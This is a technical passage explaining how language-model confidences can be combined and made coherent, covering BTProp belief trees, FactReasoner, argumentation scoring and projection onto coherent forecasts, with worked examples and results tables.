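BTProp calculates the target claim's probability from the model's confidence in that claim and in related claims, whereas a solver finds the single best combination of truth values. Hou and colleagues arrange the claims in a belief tree, where the target is the root and each claim's children are the claims that the program generated from it.

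Every claim in the tree is either true or false, but the program observes only the model's confidence in it. The program treats this confidence as noisy evidence of the truth, like a medical test that is sometimes wrong. Statisticians call this structure a hidden Markov tree because the truth values are hidden and each depends directly only on that of the parent claim.

### What a confidence says about the truth

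To estimate how noisy the readings are, Hou and colleagues took the first 120 examples from Wikibio-GPT3, a labelled collection of mainly biographies written by language models. They counted how often GPT-3.5's confidence fell in each of five ranges, separately for true and false statements, and used the resulting shares as the tree's emission probabilities. The last column below gives the probability that a claim is true given only this one reading and a prior of 0.5.

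| Confidence | Share of true claims | Share of false claims | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 and above | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

GPT-3.5 reports a confidence of 0.95 with probability 0.65 if the claim is true and 0.32 if it is false. (One sentence in the paper attaches the 0.65 to false claims, which contradicts the paper's own table.) Because GPT-3.5 was this confident about almost a third of the false statements, a reported confidence of 0.95 is weak evidence for its level and only about doubles the odds that the claim is true.

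Only a confidence in the top range raises a claim's probability. A confidence of 0.8 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.38, because GPT-3.5 gave confidences between 0.7 and 0.9 more often to false statements than to true ones. BTProp thus corrects the model's overconfidence before it compares claims.

### Combining the readings

The program also needs the probability that a related claim is true, given the truth value of its parent. Hou and colleagues call these transition probabilities. For a child of the target they are:

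| Relation | Child true if target is true | Child true if target is false |
|---|---|---|
| The two are equivalent | 1 | 0 |
| The target entails the child | 1 | 0.5 |
| The child entails the target | 0.5 | 0 |
| They contradict each other | 0 | 0.5 |

The ones and zeros in the table follow from the definitions of the relations. Logic permits any value for the other entries, and the researchers set them all to 0.5.

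Suppose the target is "the platypus is a mammal", which is true, but the model gives it a confidence of only 0.1. Based on this confidence alone, the target's probability is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.30) = 0.29, and its odds are 0.40. The program then generates two claims. "The platypus has a backbone" follows from the target and gets a confidence of 0.95, while "the platypus is a bird" contradicts the target and gets 0.1.

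If the platypus is a mammal, it must have a backbone, so the probability of observing a confidence of 0.95 in the backbone claim is 0.65. If it is not a mammal, the table gives a 0.5 probability that it has a backbone, so the probability of observing the same confidence is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.485. Observing this confidence therefore multiplies the target claim's odds by 0.65 / 0.485, or 1.34.

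If the platypus is a mammal, the claim that it is a bird is false, and a false claim gets a confidence of 0.1 with probability 0.30. If the platypus is not a mammal, the probability of that confidence is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.21. The target's odds are therefore multiplied by 0.30 / 0.21 = 1.43, which brings them to 0.40 × 1.34 × 1.43 = 0.77, a probability of 0.43.

A third claim, "the platypus is a monotreme", entails the target because monotremes are a group of mammals. If the model gives this claim a probability of 0.95, that reading has a probability of 0.485 if the target is true and 0.32 if it is false. The target's odds rise by a factor of 1.52 and its probability reaches 0.54, so the program's answer is now correct by a narrow margin.

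For larger trees, Hou and colleagues use a standard algorithm that works from the ends of the branches up to the target. For a claim u and a truth value z, let β(z, u) be the probability of all the confidences in u and the claims below it, if u has the truth value z. Then:

β(z, u) = P(confidence in u | u is z) × Σ [P(children's truth values | u is z) × Π β(child's truth value, child)]

The sum covers every combination of truth values for u's children, and the product covers the children. For a claim without children, β is the emission probability. To compute the probability that the target is true, the program divides the target's β(true) by the sum of its β(true) and β(false). It can ignore the starting probabilities because both are 0.5.

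Suppose the claim about the backbone has a child, "the platypus has a skeleton", to which the model gives 0.1. For the backbone, β(true) is now 0.65 × 0.12 = 0.078, and β(false) is 0.32 × 0.21 = 0.067. The backbone claim now multiplies the target's odds by only 1.07 instead of 1.34, so the low confidence in the skeleton has reduced those odds by a fifth. If the program had attached the skeleton claim directly to the target, the odds would have fallen by 43 per cent. Because more distant claims affect the target less, it matters less that the researchers stopped at a depth of two.

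### Consequences and premises have unequal effects

Finding a consequence false can be much stronger evidence about the target than finding it true. Proof that the platypus has no backbone would reduce the odds that it is a mammal to zero. Proof that it has one would only double them, because in the table a backbone is half as likely if the platypus is not a mammal as if it is. The reverse holds for premises. Proof that the platypus is a monotreme would establish that it is a mammal, while proof that it is not a monotreme would only halve the odds.

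The table below gives the factor by which one child without children of its own multiplies the target's odds. The last column shows the factor's limit as the readings approach perfect reliability.

| Relation | Child at 0.95 | Child at 0.1 | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two are equivalent | 2.03 | 0.40 | 0 and infinity |
| The target entails the child | 1.34 | 0.57 | 0 and 2 |
| The child entails the target | 1.52 | 0.70 | 0.5 and infinity |
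| They contradict each other | 0.66 | 1.43 | 0 and 2 |

GPT-3.5's readings were so unreliable that all these factors are far from their limits. Low confidence in one consequence therefore falls far short of refuting the target, which protects the calculation from a single mistaken answer. With a more reliable model, the same readings would change the target's probability much more.

The limit of 2 comes from the choice of 0.5. If a consequence is true with probability t when the target is false, confirming it can multiply the odds by at most 1/t. An animal that is not a mammal may well be a bird, a reptile or a fish, all of which have backbones. With t at 0.9, a confidence of 0.95 in "the platypus has a backbone" would multiply the odds by only 1.05. Producing milk is much rarer outside the mammals. With t at 0.01, the same confidence in "the platypus produces milk" would multiply the odds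 by 2.01, and a perfectly reliable reading would multiply them by 100. Using 0.5 for every consequence therefore overstates the evidence from consequences that are common when the target is false and understates the evidence from those that are rare.

### When a claim splits into parts

If BTProp has split a claim into parts, it considers them together. The claim is true exactly when all its parts are true. If the claim is false, BTProp treats every combination of true and false parts with at least one false part as equally probable. A claim with m parts has 2^m − 1 such combinations, so with three parts each has a probability of 1/7.

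With this choice, high confidence in every part raises a claim's odds more when the claim has more parts. If the model gives each part a confidence of 0.95, two parts multiply the odds by 2.4, three by 3.0 and ten by 19. Most combinations of ten truth values contain several falsehoods, so BTProp's calculation assumes that about half the parts of a false ten-part claim are false, and ten high confidences are strong evidence against that. But a false paragraph often contains only one mistake. If exactly one part of a false claim were false, ten high confidences would multiply the odds by 2.03, the same as one would. Splitting a statement can thus raise the probability BTProp assigns to it without adding any information, which may be another reason why splitting alone gave poor results in the test described earlier.

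### Results on three collections

Hou and colleagues tested BTProp on the rest of Wikibio-GPT3 and on two collections with more scientific material, FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT. They compared it with the model's raw confidence and with SelfCheckGPT, which samples more responses from the model and checks them for disagreement with the target claim. Each cell gives AUROC, then AUC-PR, as percentages.

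| Collection and model | Raw confidence | SelfCheckGPT | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikibio-GPT3, GPT-3.5 | 73.1 / 85.7 | 82.6 / 91.3 | 80.7 / 90.4 |
| Wikibio-GPT3, Llama 3 8B | 71.0 / 85.7 | 77.0 / 86.8 | 74.0 / 86.2 |
| FELM-Science, GPT-3.5 | 75.5 / 37.2 | 77.4 / 45.7 | 79.1 / 52.3 |
| FELM-Science, Llama 3 8B | 76.1 / 38.2 | 77.8 / 39.5 | 77.8 / 48.2 |
| FactCheckGPT, GPT-3.5 | 76.0 / 52.6 | 74.9 / 49.7 | 79.4 / 54.3 |
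| FactCheckGPT, Llama 3 8B | 71.9 / 47.6 | 72.5 / 46.4 | 73.9 / 49.1 |

BTProp did better than raw confidence in all six cases. SelfCheckGPT did better than BTProp on the biographies with both models, even though BTProp's emission table came from the same collection. A model that lacks the facts of someone's life probably generates different false details each time, so comparing free samples is an effective test.

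On the two scientific collections, BTProp's advantage over the best competing method was modest. Hou and colleagues report an advantage of 3 to 9 per cent. In their table, BTProp's AUROC is 0 to 3.4 points higher and its AUC-PR 1.5 to 6.6 points higher. These results date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. A current model's confidences would need a new emission table.

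The study also compares BTProp with maieutic prompting, which builds a tree of explanations and gives it to a MaxSAT solver. On FELM-Science with GPT-3.5, BTProp's F1 for finding false statements was 56.5, against 27.2 for maieutic prompting. Maieutic prompting had slightly higher accuracy (82.6 against 81.6 per cent) because most of the statements were true. On FactCheckGPT, BTProp scored higher on both measures. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using probabilities, since the two methods also generate different claims. The researchers also chose the cut-off that maximized F1 for each method that gave a score, which they couldn't do for a method that returns only true or false.

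These measures assess how well BTProp ranks or sorts statements, not its calibration. Changing the starting probability from 0.5 would multiply every target's odds by the same factor, which would affect calibration but not AUROC. For example, if 85 per cent of the claims in a collection were true, the platypus claim should have a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.54.

BTProp also needs many more queries than asking for a single confidence. For a target that it ends up trying to correct rather than split, BTProp has to attempt the split, choose a strategy, ask for the confidence, write a question, sample five answers and rewrite the claim for up to five of them. The first level of the tree alone therefore takes up to 14 calls to the language model, plus the relation model's work. SelfCheckGPT used 20 extra samples, and its results levelled off as the number of samples increased. BTProp took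 longer but reached a higher AUC-PR on the two scientific collections.

### What the calculation assumes

The emission table was measured on one model and one kind of text. Hou and colleagues reused it for the other two collections and for Llama 3, and BTProp still improved on raw confidence, so an approximate table seems good enough to rank claims. It would be less suitable for calculating a probability. Suppose a better model gave confidences of 0.9 or more to 80 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. Each confidence in that range should multiply the odds that a claim is true by 16, but the old table would multiply them by 2.

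The table also applies the same noise to every claim in the tree. The 120 examples came from finished biographies, but the model is probably overconfident more often about reasons it wrote for its own verdict.

The calculation also assumes that the relation model never makes a mistake. Once the model labels a pair as an entailment, the transition table uses probabilities of 1 and 0. If 10 per cent of these labels were wrong, and the claims in those pairs were unrelated, proof that a consequence was false should cut the target's odds by a factor of ten, not to zero. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that methods that use a generated graph in the calculation can carry errors in the graph or in the stated probabilities into the final estimate.

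The most serious assumption is that a claim's children are independent of one another once we know whether the claim is true. Even then, the children's truth values may depend on one another, and so may the model's mistakes about them.

When the program generates several corrections, their truth values depend on one another. BTProp sets the confidence in each correction to 1, which falls in the top range of the emission table. Each correction that contradicts the target then multiplies the target's odds by 0.66, and three of them multiply the odds by 0.29. For a target with an initial confidence of 0.95, three such corrections would lower the probability from 0.67 to 0.37. But if the corrections are three different dates of death, at most one can be right, and BTProp is counting the model's uncertainty about the date as three separate pieces of evidence against the target. Assuming that one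 of the three dates is right if the target is wrong, the three confidences should together multiply the odds by 0.32³ / (0.65 × 0.32²) = 0.49, which would lower the probability only to 0.50.

When the model's mistakes are dependent, the calculation counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose the target is the misconception that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The model gives it a confidence of 0.1, which makes its probability 0.29, but gives 0.95 to each of five rewordings. The relation model correctly labels each rewording as equivalent to the target, so each one multiplies the target's odds by 2.03. Together, the five multiply the odds by almost 35 and raise the probability to 0.93. If all five confidences come from the same mistaken sentence in the training data, they should count only once, and the probability should be 0.45.

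The same fault affects claims that aren't rewordings. Five premises at 0.95 that each entail the target would raise the target's probability from 0.29 to 0.76, even if the model had derived all five from the same error. Merging equivalent claims would prevent only the most obvious cases.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses a related calculation to judge whether a model understands a fact or has merely memorized it. It asks the model about neighbouring facts and assumes that, if the model has only memorized the original fact, each answer is about as likely to be right as a guess, whether or not the others are right. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 0.8 with understanding and 0.3 without it. Four right answers would then be about 51 times as likely with understanding as without it. But they would be much weaker evidence of understanding if the model could have memorized an article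 containing all four facts.

### Networks with loops and retrieved evidence

Each claim in a tree has only one parent, so a tree can't represent a passage that supports several claims or a conflict between two sources. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov network, which allows loops. It splits a long answer into single claims and retrieves passages about them from Wikipedia or Google Search. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, which assumes nothing about whether it is true, and each passage starts with 0.99, which assumes the sources are reliable.

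Each relation contributes a factor based on p, the probability that the relation model gives its label. If a passage entails a claim, the factor is 1 − p when the passage is true and the claim is false, and p otherwise. If they contradict each other, the factor is 1 − p when both are true, and p otherwise. FactReasoner multiplies all the factors for each combination of truth values. It then adds up the products for the combinations in which a claim is true and compares the total with that for the combinations in which the claim is false. ConCoRD also multiplies factors but keeps only the combination with the highest product.

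In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, one passage entails a claim with p = 0.8 and another contradicts it with p = 0.9. If the claim is true, the first passage contributes 0.8 and the second 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108. If it is false, they contribute 0.206 and 0.9. The products are 0.086 and 0.185, so the claim's probability is 0.32. The program then finds a third passage that contradicts the second and does not address the claim. This makes the second passage less credible and raises the claim's probability to 0.59.

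On the Biographies collection, FactReasoner scored an F1 of 0.83 with Llama 3.1 70B as the relation model, compared with 0.73 for FactScore, which prompts a language model to judge each claim against its passages. A version of FactReasoner that compared each claim only with the passages retrieved for it scored 0.71, so most of the gain came from using all the retrieved passages. Adding relations between passages made no difference, because most related passages gave the same information. Replacing Llama with a smaller relation model lowered F1 to 0.53, a larger effect than any change to the network. On four collections without answer keys, FactReasoner found roughly as many supported claims as other methods, but these counts don't show which method was right.

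FactReasoner's factors can make the probabilities of claims far too low, which these scores would not show. If one passage entails a single claim with p = 0.99, the claim's probability is 0.98. If the passage instead entails ten claims, each with p = 0.99 and no other evidence, the probability of each claim is only 0.55, and that of the passage itself falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Every claim starts at 0.5, so the network gives a low probability to all ten being true, and therefore to the passage being true. The verdicts are still right, because FactReasoner counts any claim above 0.5 as supported. BTProp doesn't have this problem. Its transition probabilities add up to 1 for each truth value of the parent, so adding a child has no effect until the program gets a reading for it.

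The amount of computation is another difficulty. A biography in the collection has 31 claims on average, and the program retrieves three Wikipedia passages for each. If none are duplicates, that makes 93 passages and 2,883 claim-passage pairs. The fullest version adds 8,556 ordered pairs of passages. By comparison, FactScore needs about 31 prompts per biography.

Using more links between claims also depends on the relation labels being consistent with each other. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) checked this for an NLI model that compared sampled answers to the same question. When the model labelled one answer as entailing a second and the second as entailing a third, it also labelled the first as entailing the third in 97.0 per cent of cases. Its contradiction labels held in both directions 92.8 per cent of the time.

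A network could correct the mistake about the three dates by including the contradictions between them, but it would not correct the mistake about the Great Wall, because the five rewordings are already equivalent to the target and further links between their truth values add nothing. The model's errors on the rewordings depend on each other, and the network would need another variable to represent their common source. Retrieved passages are useful mainly because their errors are likely to differ from the model's, though several websites that copied one article would share that article's errors.

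### Adding up support and attack

Argumentation methods don't require premises to entail a claim, so they can also use premises that only make it more likely. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) has a language model write arguments for and against a claim and give each argument a strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's strength. *MArgE* (2025) extends the method to arguments from several models.

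DF-QuAD combines the strengths of the supporting arguments, s₁ to sₙ, into a total S = 1 − (1 − s₁) … (1 − sₙ), and combines the strengths of the attacking arguments into a total A in the same way. If the claim starts at 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A). With one supporting argument at 0.8 and one attacking argument at 0.6, the final strength is 0.6. The original method accepts any claim whose final strength is at least 0.5.

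*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for claims whose strength is near the middle. It also uses claims with known labels to train the models that write and score the arguments. On two collections, the trained system did better than earlier argumentation methods and was competitive with models that give a verdict directly. A reader can trace exactly how the arguments and their scores led to the verdict, but the arguments may still be false.

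The strengths are not probabilities, and DF-QuAD counts repeated arguments just as BTProp does. A claim with one supporting argument at 0.5 and one attacking argument at 0.9 has a strength of 0.30. If the model writes the supporting argument five times in different words, the combined support S rises to 0.97 and the claim's strength to 0.53, so the original method would now accept the claim. Freedman and colleagues propose an extra training objective that gives similar scores to paraphrases of an argument, but five paraphrases would still count five times.

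### Multiplying confidences in the parts

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, October 2026) uses neither labelled examples nor a transition table. Its target claim is that an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools, accomplished its task. A language model repeatedly splits this claim into parts that are each necessary and together sufficient, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It then collects evidence for and against each part from the record of the agent's actions and states its confidence that the part is true. The target's probability is the product of these confidences.

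King and colleagues tested this method on software and office tasks carried out by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. On all three benchmarks, it had a lower calibration error and Brier score than asking for one overall confidence or the other methods they tried. Unlike the tests of BTProp, this test measures the quality of the probabilities. The best version cost between 4 and 7 cents per estimate. By removing components of the method, the researchers found that the gain came from rating the parts separately and combining the ratings, not from constructing the graph alone.

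With ten parts at 0.95, the product rule gives 0.60, while BTProp's rule for parts gives 0.95 if it has no reading for the whole claim. The product rule uses each stated confidence without adjusting it, so a model that gives 0.95 to everything will also mislead this method. It can't use contradictions or consequences.

Dependence between the parts can have the opposite effect here, making the product too low. If the model splits one requirement into five overlapping parts and gives each 0.9, the product is 0.59, although the correct probability may be close to 0.9. King and colleagues describe independence as a simplifying approximation and also derive the limits that hold without it.

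*IDEA* (2026), a method for decisions that depend on several uncertain factors, tries to preserve the dependence between those factors. It prompts the language model to fill in all the unknown factors at once, so that, for example, a person with a high income also tends to have a stable job. It then averages the resulting probabilities over 50 samples, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.07. The samples reflect whatever dependence the model has learned between the factors, but they cannot be used to identify which of the model's beliefs come from the same mistake.

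## Moving probabilities to the nearest coherent set

Projection makes a model's probabilities for a set of claims coherent while changing them as little as possible. It requires only those probabilities and the relations between the claims, whereas BTProp requires a table showing how the model's confidence relates to the truth. Several of BTProp's transition probabilities are also guesses.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the method with the incoherent election forecasts from the first section, which gave a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. Projection moves both forecasts to 0.45, the coherent pair with the smallest sum of squared changes. That sum is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, compared with 0.1² = 0.01 for raising the first forecast to 0.50 or lowering the second to 0.40, either of which would mean trusting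 one forecast completely.

The table shows the squared errors of the two forecasts added together.

| Outcome | Total error before | Total error after |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate wins by at least 5 per cent | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| The candidate wins by between 1 and 5 per cent | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Any other result | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The total falls whatever happens in the election, and the program does not need to know anything about the candidate to achieve this.

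### Why the total error always falls

Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1970s that this is true of any incoherent set of forecasts scored by squared error. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the probability he believes. Suppose he believes that an event has a probability of 0.6. His expected squared error is 0.24 if he reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if he reports 0.65, so he does better to report 0.6. Absolute error is not proper, because reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 would lower his expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

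The theorem shows that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better total score in every possible outcome, and that for a coherent set, no other set does at least as well in every outcome.

The proof for squared error is geometric. The horizontal axis shows the first election forecast and the vertical axis shows the second. Each possible outcome is a point with coordinates of 1 for true and 0 for false. The point is (1, 1) if the candidate wins by at least 5 per cent, (1, 0) if he wins by at least 1 but less than 5 per cent, and (0, 0) otherwise. The point (0, 1) is impossible, because a candidate who wins by at least 5 per cent also wins by at least 1 per cent. A coherent pair of forecasts is an average of the three possible points, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, so the coherent pairs fill the triangle with those points as its corners. The forecaster's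 pair, (0.40, 0.50), lies just outside the triangle, and the nearest point in it is (0.45, 0.45).

The total squared error is the squared distance between the forecasts and the point for the actual outcome. Let f be the original forecasts, g the nearest coherent point and v any possible outcome. The angle at g between the lines to f and v must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from g towards v would stay inside the triangle and bring us closer to f, so g would not be the nearest point. It follows from Pythagoras' theorem, extended to wider angles, that:

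|v − f|² ≥ |v − g|² + |g − f|²

The total error thus falls by at least the squared distance the forecasts moved, which is 0.005 in the example. The argument works for any number of claims because the coherent set is always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

The second part follows from the definition of a proper rule. Coherent forecasts match some assignment of probabilities to the outcomes. Under that assignment, any other set of forecasts has a worse expected score, so it must score worse in at least one outcome.

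De Finetti's second sense of coherence concerns bets. As *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains, a forecaster is coherent in this sense if no finite set of contracts at his own prices is certain to leave him worse off than not betting. The two senses are equivalent, and the election forecasts fail both tests. Someone could sell the forecaster a ticket that pays one dollar on a win by 5 per cent for 50 cents, and buy from him a ticket that pays one dollar on a win by 1 per cent for 40 cents, leaving him 10 cents down. He can't recover the money, because whenever the first ticket pays him a dollar, he owes a dollar on the second.

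Projection finds the nearest coherent set, which matters because other coherent sets can be less accurate than the original probabilities. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation. Dividing both by their sum gives a coherent pair, about 0.82 and 0.18. If the claim is true, this raises the total squared error from 0.050 to 0.066, while the nearest coherent pair, 0.85 and 0.15, lowers it to 0.045.

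The nearest set also depends on the scoring rule. With squared error, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.50 for the same event both move to 0.255. With the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, they move to about 0.09, because a change near 0 or 1 counts as larger than the same change near 0.5. Squared error therefore weakens very confident forecasts more than the logarithmic score does.

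### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not guarantee a better score on the target claim alone. Any probability is coherent for a single claim that could be true or false, so by the second part of the theorem no probability is certain to score better than another. If the candidate loses, the squared error of the first election forecast rises from 0.160 to 0.2025, while that of the second falls from 0.250 to 0.2025. If he wins by at least 5 per cent, the first forecast improves and the second gets worse. Both improve only if he wins by less than 5 per cent.

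Yuan and colleagues make the same point with true probabilities. If these are 0.50 and 0.40, moving both forecasts to 0.45 brings each closer to the truth. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it worse. We cannot tell from the two forecasts alone which case applies.

Projection can make the target's probability much less accurate even as it reduces the total error. In the last section's example, a model gave a confidence of 0.1 to the misconception that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but 0.95 to each of five rewordings. All six must have the same probability, so projection moves them to their average, 0.81. The total squared error falls from 4.52 to 3.92, as the theorem guarantees, but the target's own error rises from 0.01 to 0.65. Projection, like BTProp, counts each rewording as a separate claim, and the theorem does not rule out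 the error this adds to the target.

In other cases the target hardly moves. In the earlier example about Rex the poodle, the premises had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so the target needed at least 0.7 but had only 0.4. Projection divides the shortfall of 0.3 equally among the three claims, raising the target to 0.5 and lowering the premises to 0.8 and 0.7. With ten premises at 0.98, the target would need at least 0.8. If the model gave it 0.25, projection would raise it only to 0.30 and lower each premise to 0.93. A long argument therefore has little effect on the probability of its conclusion, even if the model gives every premise a probability close to 1.

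The guarantee also requires the relations to be correct. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate for US president a 0.55 chance of winning the popular vote and a 0.45 chance of winning the election. A program that wrongly assumes that the winner of the popular vote always wins the election would move both forecasts to 0.50. If the candidate then wins the popular vote but loses the election, as happened in 2000 and 2016, the total error is 0.50 instead of 0.405. If a program misses a relation, it makes a smaller correction than it could have, but the guarantee still holds because every possible outcome satisfies the relations it did find.

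### Correcting human forecasts

Researchers tested projection on people long before they tried it on language models. Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001), in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, asked college students for the chances of simple and compound weather events. None gave coherent answers. The researchers then looked for the coherent probabilities nearest to each student's answers. The probabilities they found were close to the originals and reliably more accurate in squared error.

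In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi extended the idea to panels of experts who judge different but related events. Averaging these experts' forecasts can produce incoherent probabilities even if each expert is coherent. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example. Alice gives event p a probability of 0.75 and event q 0.20. Bob gives p 0.60 and "p and q" 0.40. Chris gives 0 to both q and "p and q". The averages are 0.10 for q and 0.20 for "p and q", but "p and q" cannot be more probable than q. Osherson and Vardi's principle, coherent approximation, takes the coherent set of probabilities nearest to all the experts' forecasts together. Here it gives 0.15 to both q and "p and q" and leaves p at its average of 0.675.

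Finding the nearest coherent set is NP-hard in general. Predd and colleagues therefore adjust the forecasts for one small group of related events at a time, such as p, q and "p and q", moving them to the nearest values that are coherent within the group. They cycle through the groups until the forecasts settle. The result may not be fully coherent, but the total squared error never increases from one round to the next, whichever events occur. On the largest of their collections, with 1,598 distinct events, the program took about ten seconds, compared with several hours for Osherson and Vardi's algorithm.

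The researchers tested the program on five groups of 17 to 47 people. Business students judged share prices, other students judged economic indicators, two groups of basketball fans judged one game each, and homeowners in Houston judged local house prices and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 compound ones. The table gives Brier scores.

| Group | Original answers | Each person corrected separately | Simple average of the group | Whole group corrected together |
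|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Correcting each person's answers separately lowered the Brier score by 9 to 19 per cent. The theorem guarantees that the score will fall, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The corrected answers about share prices and Houston were still worse than answering 0.5 to every question, which scores 0.25. Separate correction also raised the average probability given to true events minus the average given to false ones in all five groups, for example from 0.129 to 0.210 in Houston. This is better evidence because the theorem does not cover that measure. More than two thirds of the events were compound,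 so the results do not show how much the forecasts of simple events improved.

Projection can also give some forecasts more weight than others. If the first election forecast had three times the weight of the second, both would move to 0.425 instead of 0.45. The guarantee would then cover the weighted total of the errors. Giving the target a very large weight would make this total depend almost entirely on the target's error, but the target would then hardly move. With weights of 99 to 1, the first election forecast would change only from 0.40 to 0.401.

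Several studies set these weights by how coherent each person's answers are. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009), in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*, argue that more coherent judges should have larger weights. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied two measures of a judge's likely credibility to nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people gave for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than those from unweighted projection and took about as long to compute.

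*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, published in 2013, comes closer to correcting a single target. The researchers wanted the probability of one event, but they also asked each forecaster for related probabilities. They used these to correct the forecaster's answer and decide how much weight to give it. In two studies, the result was up to 30 per cent better than an equal-weighted average of the forecasts. The method also helped with people who answer 0.5 to mean that they have no idea, because answering 0.5 to several related questions is often incoherent.

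Unlike projection, weighting treats incoherence as a sign that a person knows little about the subject. Because this is an assumption about people rather than a matter of logic, weighting is not guaranteed to improve accuracy, but it can improve the forecast of the target itself if coherent people do know more.

### Whether coherent models are better forecasters

Paleka and colleagues asked the corresponding question about language models. They needed a single measure of incoherence for all types of relation, so they treated the forecasts as prices in a betting market. An opponent may change the prices, and he earns or loses money according to how much his changes improve the logarithmic score. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit he can guarantee himself whatever happens. If p is the forecast for a claim and q the forecast for its negation, that profit is:

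V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation add up to 1.1 and give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the required sum of 1 by 0.1, but give a profit of 0.057. The second pair is worse because one forecast gives the claim an 11 per cent chance of being false and the other only a 1 per cent chance, an elevenfold difference. Fluri and colleagues' earlier measures mostly scored such pairs as equally bad.

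The prices the opponent would choose are coherent forecasts. In the election example, both events are priced at 0.45, and the guaranteed profit is 0.01. This calculation is thus another form of projection, using the logarithmic score instead of squared error.

The researchers tested several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. They combined the questions into sets with known relations and compared each forecaster's average profit measure with its Brier score. In the table, a positive correlation means less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

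| Relation | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one claim | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A entails B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten relations together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule for conditional probabilities was the most informative, perhaps because a forecaster can't satisfy it with a simple habit such as subtracting its last answer from 1. The correlation for negation changed sign between the two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that they tested few forecasters and that better models may be better at both tasks. For comparison, the forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 0.5,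 since including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more coherent also makes it more accurate, which a correlation across forecasters does not show. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, generates a related question for each original one, such as its negation, and gets GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for both. It then calculates the opponent's prices and returns the price for the original question as the corrected forecast. It can also apply the procedure to its own corrected forecasts, which it did up to four times in the tests.

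The program made the forecasts more coherent on the relation it used, and repeating the correction helped further. The gains were largest for negation. The corrected forecasts could still be incoherent, because the program corrects each question separately. If a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of that, the program returns about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, although the two should be equal. The forecasts did not reliably become more accurate, or more coherent on other relations.

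This result is consistent with the theorem, as the case of negation shows. With squared error, projection replaces p with the average of p and 1 − q. The new forecast's squared error is the average of the two original errors, minus a quarter of the squared gap between p + q and 1. If p is 0.9, q is 0.2 and the claim is true, the original errors are 0.01 and 0.04, the gap is 0.1, and the new error is 0.025 − 0.0025 = 0.0225. The pair's total error falls from 0.05 to 0.045, but the target's error rises from 0.01 to 0.0225. Projection helps the target only if the model's answer to the negated question is good enough compared with its answer to the original one. A generated question may be longer or more awkward than the original, so the model's answer to it may well be worse.

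### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

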